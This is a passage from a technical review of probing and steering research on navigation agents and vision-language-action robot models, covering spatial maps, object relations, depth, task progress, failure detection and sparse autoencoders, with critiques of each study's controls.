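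Wijmans and colleagues marked excursions by hand in 216 rollouts to see whether they were harder to recover. About 62% of the rollouts had at least one, and the average excursion lasted 101 steps and covered 8.23 metres. The decoders made larger errors for positions inside excursions. The researchers concluded that the agents forget excursions and keep what is relevant to reaching the goal, which would help explain why the second agents skip them.

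A second agent could also skip a dead end because the memory records it as a place to avoid. The position errors should help decide between these explanations, but the study's measure is a problem because it divides each error by the distance between the agent's past and current positions. That distance tends to be small when an agent has just finished a loop and is back near where it entered, which tends to make the relative error large. A 1-metre error counts as 0.2 if the two positions are 5 metres apart, but as 0.5 if they are 2 metres apart. Comparing errors in metres would avoid this. In the example shown, a separate decoder that marked all visited places on a map was less confident along an excursion, which favours forgetting.

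Decoders for the agent's future positions beat chance at 10 steps ahead but not at long range, and they were very inaccurate when the agent was about to backtrack. The errors before backtracking are expected, because an agent whose memory already indicated a dead end would have had no reason to enter it.

### The null result for sighted agents

Wijmans and colleagues repeated the map decoding with an agent that had a depth camera. They could not usefully repeat the transplant because this agent already took nearly optimal paths, which left little room for improvement. Its trained memory was better than an untrained one on only one of the two map scores (see the section on probes), so the evidence for a decodable map was inconclusive.

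They also say that if sighted agents keep a map, it is considerably harder to decode. The scores don't clearly support this. The sighted agent's IoU was 40.1%, higher than the blind agents' 32.5%, but the test buildings came from different collections, so the two figures aren't comparable. The main difficulty is that the untrained sighted memory scored so well by IoU, perhaps because a random LSTM passes on enough of the depth image to help the decoder.

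The null result has several possible explanations. The agent may have no map because its camera shows obstacles when it needs to avoid them. Wijmans and colleagues favour a version of this, in which map-building emerges only when the task has no easier solution. They also suggest that a sighted agent might store something sparser, such as which rooms connect, and rely on its camera for the details. A decoder that has to fill in a grid of free floor could miss this. Or the memory may contain a detailed map in a form this decoder can't read.

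Networks that receive camera images can still store floor plans. In *Evaluating Long-Term Memory in 3D Mazes*, Pasukonis, Lillicrap and Hafner (2022) trained recurrent networks on recordings of a scripted agent to predict camera images in random mazes. They then froze the networks and trained probes to predict which squares of the maze were walls. They scored the probes only on the second half of each rollout, when the agent had had time to explore.

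| Information available to the probe | Accuracy, 9×9 maze | Accuracy, 15×15 maze |
|---|---|---|
| None (average layout) | 80.8% | 78.3% |
| Current image only | 84.1% | 78.7% |
| Best recurrent memory | 94.0% | 80.5% |
| Memory trained directly on wall labels | 99.7% | 88.5% |

The best memory contained most of the layout in small mazes but was barely better than the current image in large ones. A similar network trained on the labels did much better in large mazes, so the failure there is partly due to what the training encouraged the network to keep.

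Linear probes did poorly, and accuracy improved with depth, up to four layers. On an untrained network, the four-layer probe did barely better than predicting the average layout, so its extra capacity does not explain the result. Pasukonis and colleagues also gave the probe the agent's position. A linear probe can only add the contributions of position and memory, so it can't use position to reinterpret the memory.

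*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses a design where this limitation is easy to see. It gives a probe a language model's activations and the coordinates (*x*, *y*) of one square in a grid, and the probe predicts what is there. A linear probe's score for "wall" has the form

*w* · *h* + *ux* + *vy* + *b*

Changing the activations *h* raises or lowers this score by the same amount in every square, so the probe can't represent two different arrangements of walls. Poor performance by a linear probe with this design is therefore very weak evidence that the map is missing.

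The choice of coordinates also matters. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, linear probes recovered some agents' positions relative to the centre of the coordinate system, but predicted egocentric distance, measured from the agent itself, no better than chance. Wijmans and colleagues decoded a map in fixed coordinates. A map centred on the sighted agent would be worth trying, since the agent's camera supplies information in that form.

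Other studies suggest that training on reward alone can leave useful spatial information out of an agent's memory. *Teaching Agents how to Map* (2021) added spatial training tasks for a recurrent agent with no built-in map, and the agent's success rate at finding several objects rose from 16.7% to 43.0%. Pasukonis and colleagues also trained an agent to predict object locations, which raised the average number of targets it found per rollout in 11×11 mazes from 31.4 to 44.5. An agent whose memory lacks a map might therefore still benefit from one, although a PointNav agent with a depth camera has little left to gain.

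The agents in *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* see only a 3×3 patch of the maze around them. When the researchers disrupted the most informative directions in the agents' hidden state, success fell by half. This fits the idea that limited senses encourage an agent to build and use a spatial memory. A more direct test would be to train otherwise identical agents with progressively wider views and decode a map from each.

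### Objects and free space in sighted agents

A sighted agent's memory may contain information about places and objects that are out of view, even if it has no detailed floor plan. In *Learning Generalizable Visual Representations via Interactive Gameplay*, Weihs, Kembhavi and colleagues (2019) trained agents in AI2-THOR to play a game in which one hides an object and the other looks for it. They then trained linear probes on the agents' recurrent memory and tested the probes with new objects in new rooms.

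The probes predicted whether an object was inside or behind a container with 71.5% accuracy, compared with 63.4% for the best alternative network. Their accuracy in locating an object that had moved completely out of sight was 64%, compared with 59.6%. They also predicted whether the agent's previous view had contained more free space than its current one with 84.9% accuracy. Because these agents have a built-in map that stores image features by location, the results can't show whether maps emerge without one, but the agents do retain information about things they no longer see.

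Weihs and colleagues also tested whether this information affected behaviour. They turned the searching agent away from a hidden object it had just seen, removed the object and moved the agent four more steps. A probe could still detect that the agent had seen the object. The agent was also more likely than a control agent to turn back towards where the object had been, but the difference in log-odds was only 0.08, which would raise a 50% chance of turning back to 52%.

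Khandelwal and colleagues tested what probes can predict from a single image, using the frozen encoders described in the previous section. Their probes predicted whether the agent could pick up an object from its current position, with an accuracy of 67.7% using CLIP features and 63.8% using ImageNet features. CLIP's advantage was larger when the probe had to identify which of nine parts of the image contained each object. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed objects and false detections, was 0.452, compared with 0.387 for ImageNet. A probe on an agent's memory should beat scores like these before we conclude that the memory holds more than the current view.

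Information can also be lost before it reaches the memory. Khandelwal and colleagues got their 31.5% accuracy for free space by averaging CLIP's features over the image. When they condensed the features with CLIP's own method instead, accuracy fell to 25.7%.

*Selective Visual Representations Improve Convergence and Generalization for Embodied AI* (2023) added a narrow bottleneck to an ObjectNav agent's visual features, forcing it to discard information. Linear probes then found less information about objects other than the target, but more about whether the target was visible within a metre and how far away it was. The agent also navigated better towards the target in the last part of its search. If a probe can't find information about an object in a capable agent's activations, the agent may have learned to discard it.

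## Object relations, depth and segmentation inside manipulation models

A robot arm at a table usually has the whole scene in view, so its network relies less on remembering places than a navigation agent does and more on working out how objects relate. For example, it may need to determine which bowl is next to the ramekin, how far away that bowl is and whether the gripper is holding it. LIBERO's simulator provides exact ground truth for all of these, and most probing studies on VLAs use LIBERO tasks.

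### Symbolic states in OpenVLA

Lu and colleagues wanted to connect OpenVLA to DIARC, a cognitive architecture that reasons with explicit statements and rules. DIARC needs facts like on(bowl, plate), but OpenVLA outputs only movement commands, so they tested whether probes could recover those facts from OpenVLA's activations.

They used a copy of OpenVLA fine-tuned on LIBERO-Spatial. They trained 66 linear probes, two for each of its 33 activation vectors, with one for the object atoms and one for the action atoms.

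Decoding accuracy was above 0.90 in most layers for both object relations and action atoms such as grasped(bowl). The results did not show the expected pattern, in which object relations would be easiest to decode in early layers and action atoms in later ones, once the network had combined the image with the instruction.

Lu and colleagues blame the tasks, which vary too little. Apart from the two bowls, the layout is fixed, and the robot always picks up one of the bowls and puts it on the plate. This lack of variety may have hidden a real difference between early and late layers. It is a problem for VLAs as well as probes. *RageVLA* (2026) reports that models that do well on LIBERO collapse under two of the changes in LIBERO-PRO, a modified version of the benchmark.

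A probe on these tasks could also predict many relations from the instruction alone. Each instruction describes where the target bowl is, and Zhu and colleagues found when they built LIBERO-Probing that demonstrations of the same task often start from nearly identical layouts. For example, if the instruction mentions the bowl in the top drawer, inside(bowl, drawer) is true at the start, and the bowl is on the same side of the plate as the cabinet. Running OpenVLA on the same image with a different instruction would show which input the probe relies on.

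Lu and colleagues report no majority-class, shuffled-label or untrained baseline, so their only comparison is between layers. The low score at the initial embedding is a poor substitute for an untrained network. OpenVLA splits its input into tokens (small pieces of image or text), which exchange information only inside the layers. If the researchers took each vector from a single token, the vector at the embedding would contain almost nothing about the rest of the scene, so accuracy could rise after the first layer even in a network with random weights.

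They also dropped two predicates, turned-on and on-table, because their atoms hardly varied. This makes sense for turned-on, since the only appliance is a stove that stays off. It is odd for on-table, because in their example on-table(bowl) becomes false when the robot lifts the bowl. That atom would have been one of the more useful ones to test.

The finished system runs the probes while the robot works, using the best layer for each kind of atom. DIARC receives the results as statements and can check them for contradictions, such as a bowl that is both on the plate and in the drawer. Such a contradiction may come from a probe error even when OpenVLA is handling the bowl correctly.

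### Depth, masks and matching points

LIBERO-Probing provides more detailed labels than a list of true-or-false statements. Zhu and colleagues used its depth maps, object masks and matching points to compare three models: OpenVLA and two versions of it trained with knowledge of three-dimensional structure. They froze each model, took the activations for every image patch at layer 24, and trained a small output head on them for each kind of label.

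The depth head is a linear probe whose output has to be positive. For the activations *h*ₚ of patch *p*, the predicted depth is

*ẑ*ₚ = log(1 + exp(*w* · *h*ₚ + *b*))

and the program then enlarges the coarse grid of depths to the size of the image. The segmentation head gives each patch one score per object class and one for the background. The matching head turns every patch from both cameras into a list of 256 numbers. Given a point in the wrist camera's image, it picks the most similar patch in the other camera's 16-by-16 grid, where a random guess would be right once in 256 tries.

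One depth score is the share of pixels where the predicted and true depths differ by a factor of less than 1.25. For a bowl 1 metre away, any prediction between 0.8 and 1.25 metres counts as correct, which is far too loose for grasping. Zhu and colleagues also use a factor of 1.03, which allows an error of about 3 centimetres at that distance.

They chose test data more strictly than Lu and colleagues did. They picked five dissimilar demonstrations from each task's 50, starting with one and repeatedly adding the demonstration farthest from those already chosen. They then trained the probes on 122 tasks and tested them on 8 others. The VLAs had probably already seen the test tasks, since they trained on LIBERO. Many objects also appear in both the training and test tasks.

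### Two ways to add three-dimensional knowledge

Both modified models learned from VGGT, a network that infers three-dimensional structure from ordinary images. *Spatial Forcing* (2025) aligns the VLA's activations with VGGT's features directly. Let *Z*ᵢ be the VLA's activations for patch *i* and *T*ᵢ the corresponding VGGT features, converted to the same length. Training then reduces

*L* = −Σ (*Z*ᵢ · *T*ᵢ) / (|*Z*ᵢ| |*T*ᵢ|)

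so each patch's activations must point in the same direction as VGGT's features for that patch.

Zhu and colleagues propose RIGID, which aligns the relationships between patches. In its basic form, training reduces the difference between two tables of similarities, *ZZ*ᵀ and *TT*ᵀ, whose entries compare every patch with every other. Suppose the VLA has activations (1, 0) and (0, 1) for two patches, and VGGT has (0, 1) and (−1, 0). Patch by patch, the directions are at right angles, so the direct method would force the VLA to change. But in both networks the two patches have a similarity of 0 to each other, so the relational method would leave the VLA alone. Any rotation *R* of the activations has the same property, because

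(*ZR*)(*ZR*)ᵀ = *ZRR*ᵀ*Z*ᵀ = *ZZ*ᵀ

RIGID uses VGGT's attention maps, which record how strongly each patch draws on the others. RIGID's training penalty grows with the distance between the VLA's attention and VGGT's, so missing by one patch adds a smaller penalty than missing by ten.

On LIBERO-Probing, the RIGID model scored higher than the Spatial Forcing model on depth, segmentation and matching. The segmentation result is the most interesting, because the extra training was about geometry and did not teach either model the names of objects. It fits the researchers' claim that direct alignment overwrites some of what the VLA had learned. *Spatial Forcing* also presents depth probing as evidence for its method. The two papers don't conflict, since direct alignment could improve on no alignment and still do worse than RIGID.

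Standard success rates would not have revealed any difference, as both models average 98.5% on LIBERO. Zhu and colleagues did find one on LIBERO-Plus, which changes the tasks in seven ways, including the camera position and the wording. They trained otherwise similar models with different targets from VGGT and tested them on the LIBERO-Spatial tasks:

| What the VLA had to match | Success with moved camera | Success with changed instruction | Success overall |
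|---|---|---|---|
| Features, patch by patch | 57.2% | 93.3% | 78.2% |
| Similarities between features | 68.6% | 96.9% | 83.9% |
| Attention maps (RIGID) | 90.4% | 77.4% | 86.6% |

We would expect better depth information to help when the camera is moved, and RIGID has a large advantage in that case. Its lower score with changed instructions is harder to reconcile with the claim that it preserves the VLA's original abilities, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this weakness.

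They attribute the damage from direct alignment to rank collapse, in which the activations vary along fewer independent directions. They measure this with effective rank, which is high when the variation is spread evenly over many directions. Adding a penalty against collapse to the direct method raised its effective rank from 248.0 to 258.8 and its success rate from 72.9% to 78.6%. Pushing RIGID toward collapse lowered its effective rank from 306.3 to 278.5 and its success rate from 85.2% to 80.8%. This is better evidence than a correlation, but the researchers acknowledge that the penalties may have affected training in other ways.

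Probing at layer 24 may favor the two methods, because both apply their extra training at that layer and it should have the most effect there. Unmodified OpenVLA might encode depth better at another layer. The fixed camera also shows much the same table in many tasks, so the average-depth baseline is probably strong, and the differences between models are more informative than the scores themselves.

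### Changes in OpenVLA's own embeddings

A VLA receives the current image as input, so finding facts about the current scene in its activations is not very surprising. Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA* and look for information about the future instead. They ask whether OpenVLA has an internal world model, meaning some information about how one state leads to the next.

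Their labels do not come from the simulator. They take the embedding *e*ₜ, the list of numbers into which OpenVLA first converts its input, and compute how much it changes over the next *K* steps:

Δ*e* = *e*ₜ₊*ₖ* − *e*ₜ

The researchers trained linear and MLP probes on activations at layers 7, 15, 22 and 30 to predict the change from *e*ₜ to *e*ₜ₊*ₖ*, with *K* set to 1, 3, 10 and 30. Predicting *e*ₜ₊*ₖ* itself would be too easy, because consecutive images are almost the same and a probe could copy the current one. The data covered 400 LIBERO episodes and 66,931 steps.

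They score the probes by *R*², the share of the variation in the labels that the probe explains:

*R*² = 1 − Σ(*y* − *ŷ*)² / Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)²

Here *ȳ* is the average label. A perfect probe has an *R*² of 1, and one that always predicts the average has an *R*² of 0.

Of the 128 combinations of probe, layer, *K* and task group, 123 had a positive *R*². The researchers shuffled the labels 100 times for each of these, and the real labels always gave a higher score than the shuffled ones. They also trained probes on the raw embeddings, and the best probe with access to activations always did better. The second control is more informative because it shows that OpenVLA's layers made the coming change easier to predict.

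Molinari and colleagues conclude that OpenVLA encodes a world model. A simpler explanation is that the activations, unlike the raw embedding, contain the action the network is about to output. The arm takes up part of the image, so a probe that can decode the next action can predict some of the next change without any information about how objects respond to being pushed or lifted. A baseline that uses both the embedding and the chosen action would help separate these explanations.

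The longer intervals have a similar problem. *R*² rises with *K*, but LIBERO demonstrations of the same task unfold in similar ways, so a probe that identifies the task and its current stage could predict the usual change over the next 30 steps. Comparing the probe's predictions with the average change at that stage would show whether the probe does any better.

### The result of a candidate action

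Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, give the action to the probe explicitly. They argue that a robot's decisions depend on what would happen if it moved in a certain way, so a probe should predict a quantity after a candidate action as well as its current value. Let *x* be the physical state, *u* a sequence of actions and *F*ᵤ(*x*) the state that results from it. If ψ is a quantity such as the height of a mug, earlier probes predict ψ(*x*), and Jeong and colleagues want to predict

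ψ(*F*ᵤ(*x*))

Suppose a mug is 12 cm in front of the gripper and 5 cm to its left, so it is 13 cm away. Moving the gripper 5 cm forward changes the distance to 8.6 cm, moving it 5 cm left changes it to 12 cm, and moving it 5 cm back changes it to 17.7 cm. A probe for the current distance outputs 13 cm before each of these moves. It would also output 13 cm for a mug 5 cm ahead and 12 cm to the left, where moving the gripper 5 cm forward leaves a distance of 12 cm instead of 8.6 cm.

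A linear probe can handle this if its weights depend on the action. Let (*a*, *b*) be the offset from the gripper to the mug and (*p*, *q*) the gripper's move. The squared distance afterwards is

(*a* − *p*)² + (*b* − *q*)² = (*a*² + *b*²) − 2*pa* − 2*qb* + (*p*² + *q*²)

This is the dot product of a state list and an action list. The state list, (*a*² + *b*², *a*, *b*, 1), would have to be decodable from the activations. The weights come from the action list, (1, −2*p*, −2*q*, *p*² + *q*²). For the forward move, the sum is 169 − 120 − 0 + 25 = 74, so the distance is √74, or about 8.6. The calculation assumes that the mug stays put. If the gripper is already holding the mug, the mug moves with it and the distance does not change.

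Jeong and colleagues write the general form as

ψ(*F*ᵤ(*x*)) = λ(*x*) · γ(*u*)

where λ(*x*) is the network's representation and γ(*u*) the list of weights for that action. They prove that for smooth physical systems and sufficiently short action sequences, some representation exists that makes such a probe as accurate as one likes. The theorem does not show that a trained VLA has this representation. It also requires smooth physics, whereas a mug's motion changes abruptly when the gripper touches it, so the experiments have to establish whether the idea works for grasping.

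They describe a whole sequence of actions by its signature, a list of integrals that captures the order of the movements. For a wheeled robot, one entry multiplies each turn by the driving that comes after it. If the robot turns at 1 radian per second for half a second and then drives at 1 metre per second for half a second, the entry is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If it drives first and then turns, the entry is 0. The total turning and driving are the same both times, but only the robot that turns first ends up off to one side.

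### Thirty-two futures from the same state

The experiment used OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA that outputs eight actions at a time, on a task with two mugs and two plates. Jeong and colleagues ran the robot from 50 starting layouts and saved the simulator's state every 16 steps. From each of 404 saved states, they ran the model's original eight actions and 31 variations on them, restoring the state before each run. This gave them 12,928 outcomes with exact mug positions. Researchers could not collect this data on a physical robot, because they could not return a half-lifted mug to exactly the same position 32 times.

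The probes used activations from the last layer before the part of the network that outputs actions. The table gives *R*² on held-out rollouts.

| Quantity | Current value | Value after the actions, from a probe that ignores them | Value after the actions, from a probe that uses them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height of white mug | 0.956 | 0.636 | 0.946 |
| Height of yellow-and-white mug | 0.965 | 0.620 | 0.959 |
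| Horizontal position (*x*) of white mug | 0.777 | 0.671 | 0.767 |
| Horizontal position (*x*) of yellow-and-white mug | 0.580 | 0.453 | 0.593 |

The probe that ignores the actions predicts that the mug will stay where it is. Including the actions improves the height prediction most. The remaining error in horizontal position comes mainly from estimating the mug's current position.

The researchers also predicted the change in each mug coordinate separately from its starting value. They compared a probe that multiplies state and action terms together, as in the distance formula, with one that adds them and so gives an action the same effect in every state. The multiplying probe reached an *R*² of 0.90 to 0.98, compared with 0.80 to 0.95 for the adding one. More flexible neural networks improved on the multiplying probe by at most about 0.03.

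Jeong and colleagues take this as evidence that the network encodes what an action will do to the objects. That is a fair description of the probe's output, but the network may need to encode very little for the probe to succeed. A mug that the gripper is holding moves with it, and a mug on the table usually stays still. The change in a mug's height is then roughly

Δheight = grasped × (upward movement of the gripper)

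where "grasped" is 1 or 0. The activations only have to indicate whether the gripper holds the mug, and the action supplies the rest. Lu and colleagues had already looked for grasped(bowl) in OpenVLA, so the new result may partly reflect the same information. A baseline with the simulator's grasp label and the candidate actions, but no activations, would show how much more there is to explain. Cases where the gripper nudges a mug without holding it would be especially useful, because there the outcome depends on the exact positions of both.

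The design still improves on a probe for the current state. It also addresses the weakness in the study by Molinari and colleagues, because the probe receives the action as an input and so can't score better merely by working out which action the robot will take. Jeong and colleagues also used gripper-to-mug distance to steer the robot, which the next section covers.

### Task progress

A robot that is about to fail often stops getting anywhere, so a probe for progress could serve as an alarm. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, built one for π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence. Their label requires no object positions, only the length *T* of a recorded demonstration:

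τ = 1 − *t*/*T*

The label, τ, falls from 1 at the start of a demonstration to 0 at the end. The researchers fine-tuned π0.5 on ten tasks from VLABench, another set of simulated manipulation tasks, and trained linear probes on each layer to predict τ. At layer 0 of the language model, the *R*² was 0.95. Since τ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, this means a typical error of about 6% of the demonstration's length, compared with 29% for always guessing the middle.

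Larger probes did far better on real labels than on shuffled ones, so memorisation does not explain the result. Probes could also decode progress from PaliGemma, the vision-language model π0.5 is based on, before any robot training. They did much better on π0.5, even before it was fine-tuned on VLABench, which suggests that progress became easier to decode with general robot training.

Bhardwaj and colleagues then kept the image the same and changed the object named in the instruction, for example from a pear to an apple. The layer-0 probe gave almost the same output, so it was probably tracking how far the arm had got through a familiar motion, whether or not the instruction called for that motion. The same test would have been useful for Lu and colleagues' probes.

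They trained another probe at layer 10 on data that included mismatched instructions, and labeled every mismatched example 1, meaning no progress. This probe did respond to the changed instruction, but its *R*² on normal examples fell to 0.33, with a typical error of about 24%. The researchers say the label is only a stand-in, because nobody had recorded the robot carrying out the new instruction from that point. The probe may therefore have learned to detect a mismatch between the image and the instruction, without measuring progress on the new task.

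### Warning signs of failure

To turn the progress probe into an alarm, Bhardwaj and colleagues compare its output with the time left on a normal schedule:

*V*(*t*) = τ̂ − (1 − *t*/*E*[*T*])

where τ̂ is the probe's output and *E*[*T*] the usual number of steps for that instruction. If a task usually takes 200 steps, 40% should remain at step 120. If the probe's output is 0.75, *V* is 0.35, and the alarm goes off if the researcher has set the threshold at 0.3. A slow but successful rollout of 300 steps would have 60% remaining at that point, so an accurate probe would give a *V* of 0.2 and the alarm would stay off.

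The researchers tested the alarm on images altered with noise, colour shifts, blur and similar changes. They found it competitive with existing detectors, including supervised ones that need labelled examples of abnormal behaviour. However, detecting altered images does not show that the alarm can detect failed tasks. The alarm also uses the layer-0 probe, which hardly responds to the instruction, so a robot that smoothly picks up the apple when asked for the pear would appear to be on schedule.

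In *Interpretable Signals Reveal Failure-Relevant Representations in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Yang and Mokalla ran π0.5 on LIBERO tasks and trained probes on its action expert, the part of the network that generates movements, to predict the direction of the action and the state of the gripper. They then tested whether summaries of the probes' outputs over a rollout, along with summaries of the network's attention to the image, could predict whether the rollout would fail.

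The action-direction probe's confidence was the strongest signal. Attention was also predictive, while the gripper probe was weaker. A comparison with baseline probes trained on random labels showed that meaningful direction labels mattered, so an arbitrary summary of the activations would not have worked as well.

Failures are rare in this setting, which makes such results hard to confirm. Zhu and colleagues list an average success rate of 96.9% for π0.5 on LIBERO. At that rate, 1,000 rollouts would contain about 31 failures. If most of these came from a few difficult tasks, a detector could do well just by recognising the task. Testing it on each task separately would avoid this, but each test would have very few failures.

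### Comparing the probing studies

The scores in these studies are hard to compare because the labels, layers and tests all differ. Lu and colleagues found little difference between most layers, while Bhardwaj and colleagues decoded progress best from early layers but needed a later one for a probe that responds to the instruction. Zhu and colleagues probed only the layer their training had targeted. These results don't support a common rule about where VLAs encode scene facts.

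| Study | Label | Model and layers | Main controls | Held-out test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Object relations, grasp, subgoal | OpenVLA, embedding and all 32 layers | Comparison between layers only | New rollouts of the same tasks |
| Zhu and colleagues | Depth, object masks, matching points | OpenVLA and two modified versions, layer 24 | Same probes on each model | New tasks |
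| Molinari and colleagues | Change in the model's own embedding | OpenVLA, layers 7, 15, 22 and 30 | Raw embeddings, shuffled labels | Separate test data from the same task groups |
| Jeong and colleagues | Mug and gripper positions after candidate actions | OpenVLA-OFT, last layer | Probes that ignore the action or add its effect | New rollouts of one task |
| Bhardwaj and colleagues | Share of the task remaining | π0.5, all layers, mainly 0 and 10 | Shuffled labels, changed instructions, model before robot training | New demonstrations, changed instructions |

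## Changing internal features to see whether behaviour follows

Whether a VLA uses a fact that a probe can decode depends on how its later layers read the activations. Suppose a robot's upward speed *a* is a weighted sum of its activations, *a* = *u* · *h*. Adding a vector *v* to the activations with strength α changes the speed by

Δ*a* = α (*u* · *v*)

Suppose the network has two activations, the first of which tracks the colour of the table, and the speed depends on them with weights *u* = (0, 2). A probe with weights (1, 0) decodes the colour perfectly. Adding 5 to the second activation changes the speed by 10, but adding 5 to the first doesn't change it, so the colour has no effect on the movement even though the network encodes it.

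Interventions are better at showing that a network uses a concept than at ruling it out, because a change can have no effect even when the network does use the concept. Suppose two activations both track the distance to a mug and almost always agree. A probe can put all its weight on the first, even if the robot's speed depends only on the second. Changing the activations along the probe's weights would then leave the speed unchanged, although the robot does use the distance.

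### Rerunning a scene with one internal change

In a simulator, a researcher can run the robot normally, return every object to its starting position, and run it again with one internal change. An easier layout then can't explain any difference in outcome. With π0.5, both runs should also start from the same random noise, because the model's action expert refines that noise into a series of movements over several passes, a procedure called flow matching. With different noise, even two unmodified runs could differ.

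The two runs receive the same images only until the robot's movements differ. After that, the edited robot's camera shows a different view, so later differences in its activations come partly from the edit and partly from the new view. Researchers who want only the immediate effect can feed one recorded image to the network twice, with and without the edit, and compare the outputs. This is much faster than a rollout, but it doesn't show whether the robot would have recovered from the change and finished the task.

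Dwivedi and colleagues disabled units in navigation agents. In VLAs, researchers more often work with directions, which are weighted combinations of many activations. Steering means adding a direction or changing its strength while the robot runs.

### Directions named by words

The first framework for steering VLAs through their internal activations came from Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*. They studied OpenVLA and π0, the predecessor of π0.5. Both contain a language model, and each layer of a language model has a feed-forward block that adds a sum of fixed vectors to the activations:

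*h* → *h* + Σ *m*ᵢ *v*ᵢ

Here *v*ᵢ is the vector belonging to neuron *i*, and *m*ᵢ is how active that neuron is at the moment. The method has five steps:

1. Take the vector *v*ᵢ of each neuron.
2. Compare it with the embedding *e* of every word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary, using the score *v*ᵢ · *e*.
3. Group neurons whose highest-scoring words have related meanings, such as "fast" or "up".
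4. While the robot runs, change the activations of one group. Fixing *m*ᵢ at α adds (α − *m*ᵢ)*v*ᵢ to the layer's output.
5. Compare the robot's movements with and without the change.

Suppose a neuron's vector is (2, 0), the embedding of "fast" is (0.9, 0.1) and that of "bowl" is (0.1, 0.9). The scores are 1.8 and 0.2, so the neuron belongs with "fast". If its activation is normally 0.5 and the researcher fixes it at 3, the layer's output changes by (5, 0).

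Häon and colleagues found internal directions for how fast and which way the robot moves this way, and used them to change both models' behaviour without further training. They tested the method in LIBERO and on a UR5, a physical robot arm. Unlike probing, the method needs no simulator labels to find a concept, because the concepts' names come from the vocabulary. The simulator's record is useful in the last step, for measuring whether the gripper moved faster or higher.

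That measurement is essential because a VLA outputs movements instead of words. A direction that resembles "fast" in the vocabulary may have stopped being related to speed during robot training, or may never have affected the arm.

*Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on colour, using a version of π0.5 fine-tuned to move a physical arm towards red or yellow chips. The robot received the neutral instruction "Approach the chips" while six directions linked to words such as "crimson" or "golden" were amplified. It showed no consistent preference for the chosen colour, and its behaviour overlapped with its behaviour under six random vectors. Naming the colour in the instruction worked better. This result doesn't refute the original finding, because the test covered one strength and ten rollouts per condition,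 and colour is a different kind of concept from speed. But it suggests that amplifying a word's direction does not reliably steer behaviour towards the word's meaning.

### The smallest change that moves a probe

A linear probe can also supply the steering direction. If the probe's output is *ŷ* = *w* · *h* + *b* and the researcher wants it to be *y*\*, the smallest change to the activations that achieves this is

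*h*′ = *h* + [(*y*\* − *ŷ*) / |*w*|²] *w*

Suppose a probe with weights (3, 4) gives the distance from gripper to mug as 13 cm, and the target is 8 cm. The difference is −5 and |*w*|² is 25, so the change to the activations is −5/25 times the weights, or (−0.6, −0.8), which has length 1. Changing only the first activation would require a shift of 1.67. A smaller change is better because it is less likely to disturb other information. The formula only guarantees a change in the probe's output, however. Whether the gripper moves closer to the mug depends on the later layers. Jeong and colleagues used gripper-to-mug distance to steer OpenVLA-OFT.

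In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues combined linear probes with optimal control, a branch of engineering that looks for the smallest intervention that keeps a system on target. They report that lightweight linear changes reliably steered π0.5 and left it able to carry out its tasks.

They also found that linear probes recovered action-relevant features accurately from π0.5 but poorly from OpenVLA. This seems to conflict with the accuracies above 0.90 that Lu and colleagues reported for OpenVLA. One reason may be that Lu and colleagues mostly decoded relations between objects, which are less directly tied to the robot's movements. Their study also lacked a majority-class baseline, so the high accuracies may partly reflect imbalanced classes.

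### How a sparse autoencoder splits activations into features

Probes and word lists can only find concepts that somebody thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns a dictionary of directions from the activations alone. It is based on the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has activation dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, and that only a few of these concepts are present at any one moment.

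An encoder turns the activations *h* into a list of feature strengths *z*, most of which are zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activations as a weighted sum of the dictionary's directions *d*ᵢ:

*ĥ* = *b* + Σ *z*ᵢ *d*ᵢ

In the classic version, training reduces

*L* = |*h* − *ĥ*|² + λ Σ |*z*ᵢ|

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises using many features or large strengths. Suppose *h* = (3, 4) and the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE can rebuild *h* exactly from the first two directions with strengths 3 and 4, or from the third alone with strength 5. The penalty is 7λ with two features and 5λ with one, so training favours the single feature.

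Recent SAEs often replace the penalty with a fixed limit on active features. Jin and colleagues allow an average of 64 per activation vector, with dictionaries of 32,768 features for OpenVLA and 1,024 for π0.5's action expert. An extra training term revives features that have stopped firing.

### Good reconstructions that break the robot

One way to test an SAE is to run the robot with the SAE's reconstruction *ĥ* in place of the real activations. Jin and colleagues did this at several layers and found that even a small reconstruction error can make the robot fail. At layer 16 of OpenVLA, the SAE explained 99.9% of the variance in the activations, yet the success rate on LIBERO fell from 68% to zero. At the last layer, the success rate was 34.8%. With π0.5, success stayed above 95% at every layer they tested.

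They attribute the difference to the format of the actions. OpenVLA divides each of its seven action values into 256 bins and outputs the highest-scoring bin. If two bins score 5.02 and 5.00, an error of 0.03 can switch the choice. Failed robots typically came to choose movements close to zero and kept doing so, since a motionless robot keeps receiving the same image. π0.5 outputs continuous values, so a small internal error tends to cause only a small error in movement.

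Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, found a similar contrast. SAE reconstructions reduced OpenVLA's success to zero at every layer but the last, whereas OpenVLA-OFT, which outputs continuous values, still succeeded in 99.2% of rollouts. They conclude that the action format determines whether SAEs are usable. That is plausible, but OpenVLA-OFT also outputs eight actions at a time, so continuous output is not the only difference between the models. Success also depends on where the SAE is attached. On LIBERO-Spatial, Jin and colleagues got 83% success when they reconstructed the output of OpenVLA's final feed-forward block, but 67% when they reconstructed the full activations after it.

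Averaging can also destroy information that the robot needs. π0.5's action expert processes 50 future movements in parallel, each with its own activations. Grant and colleagues found that an SAE trained on the average of these activations reduced success from 96% to 8%, while one that handled each movement separately reduced it only to 94%. Averaging doesn't always reduce success, however, as the averaged version did slightly better in another model, X-VLA.

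### Events that give features a meaning

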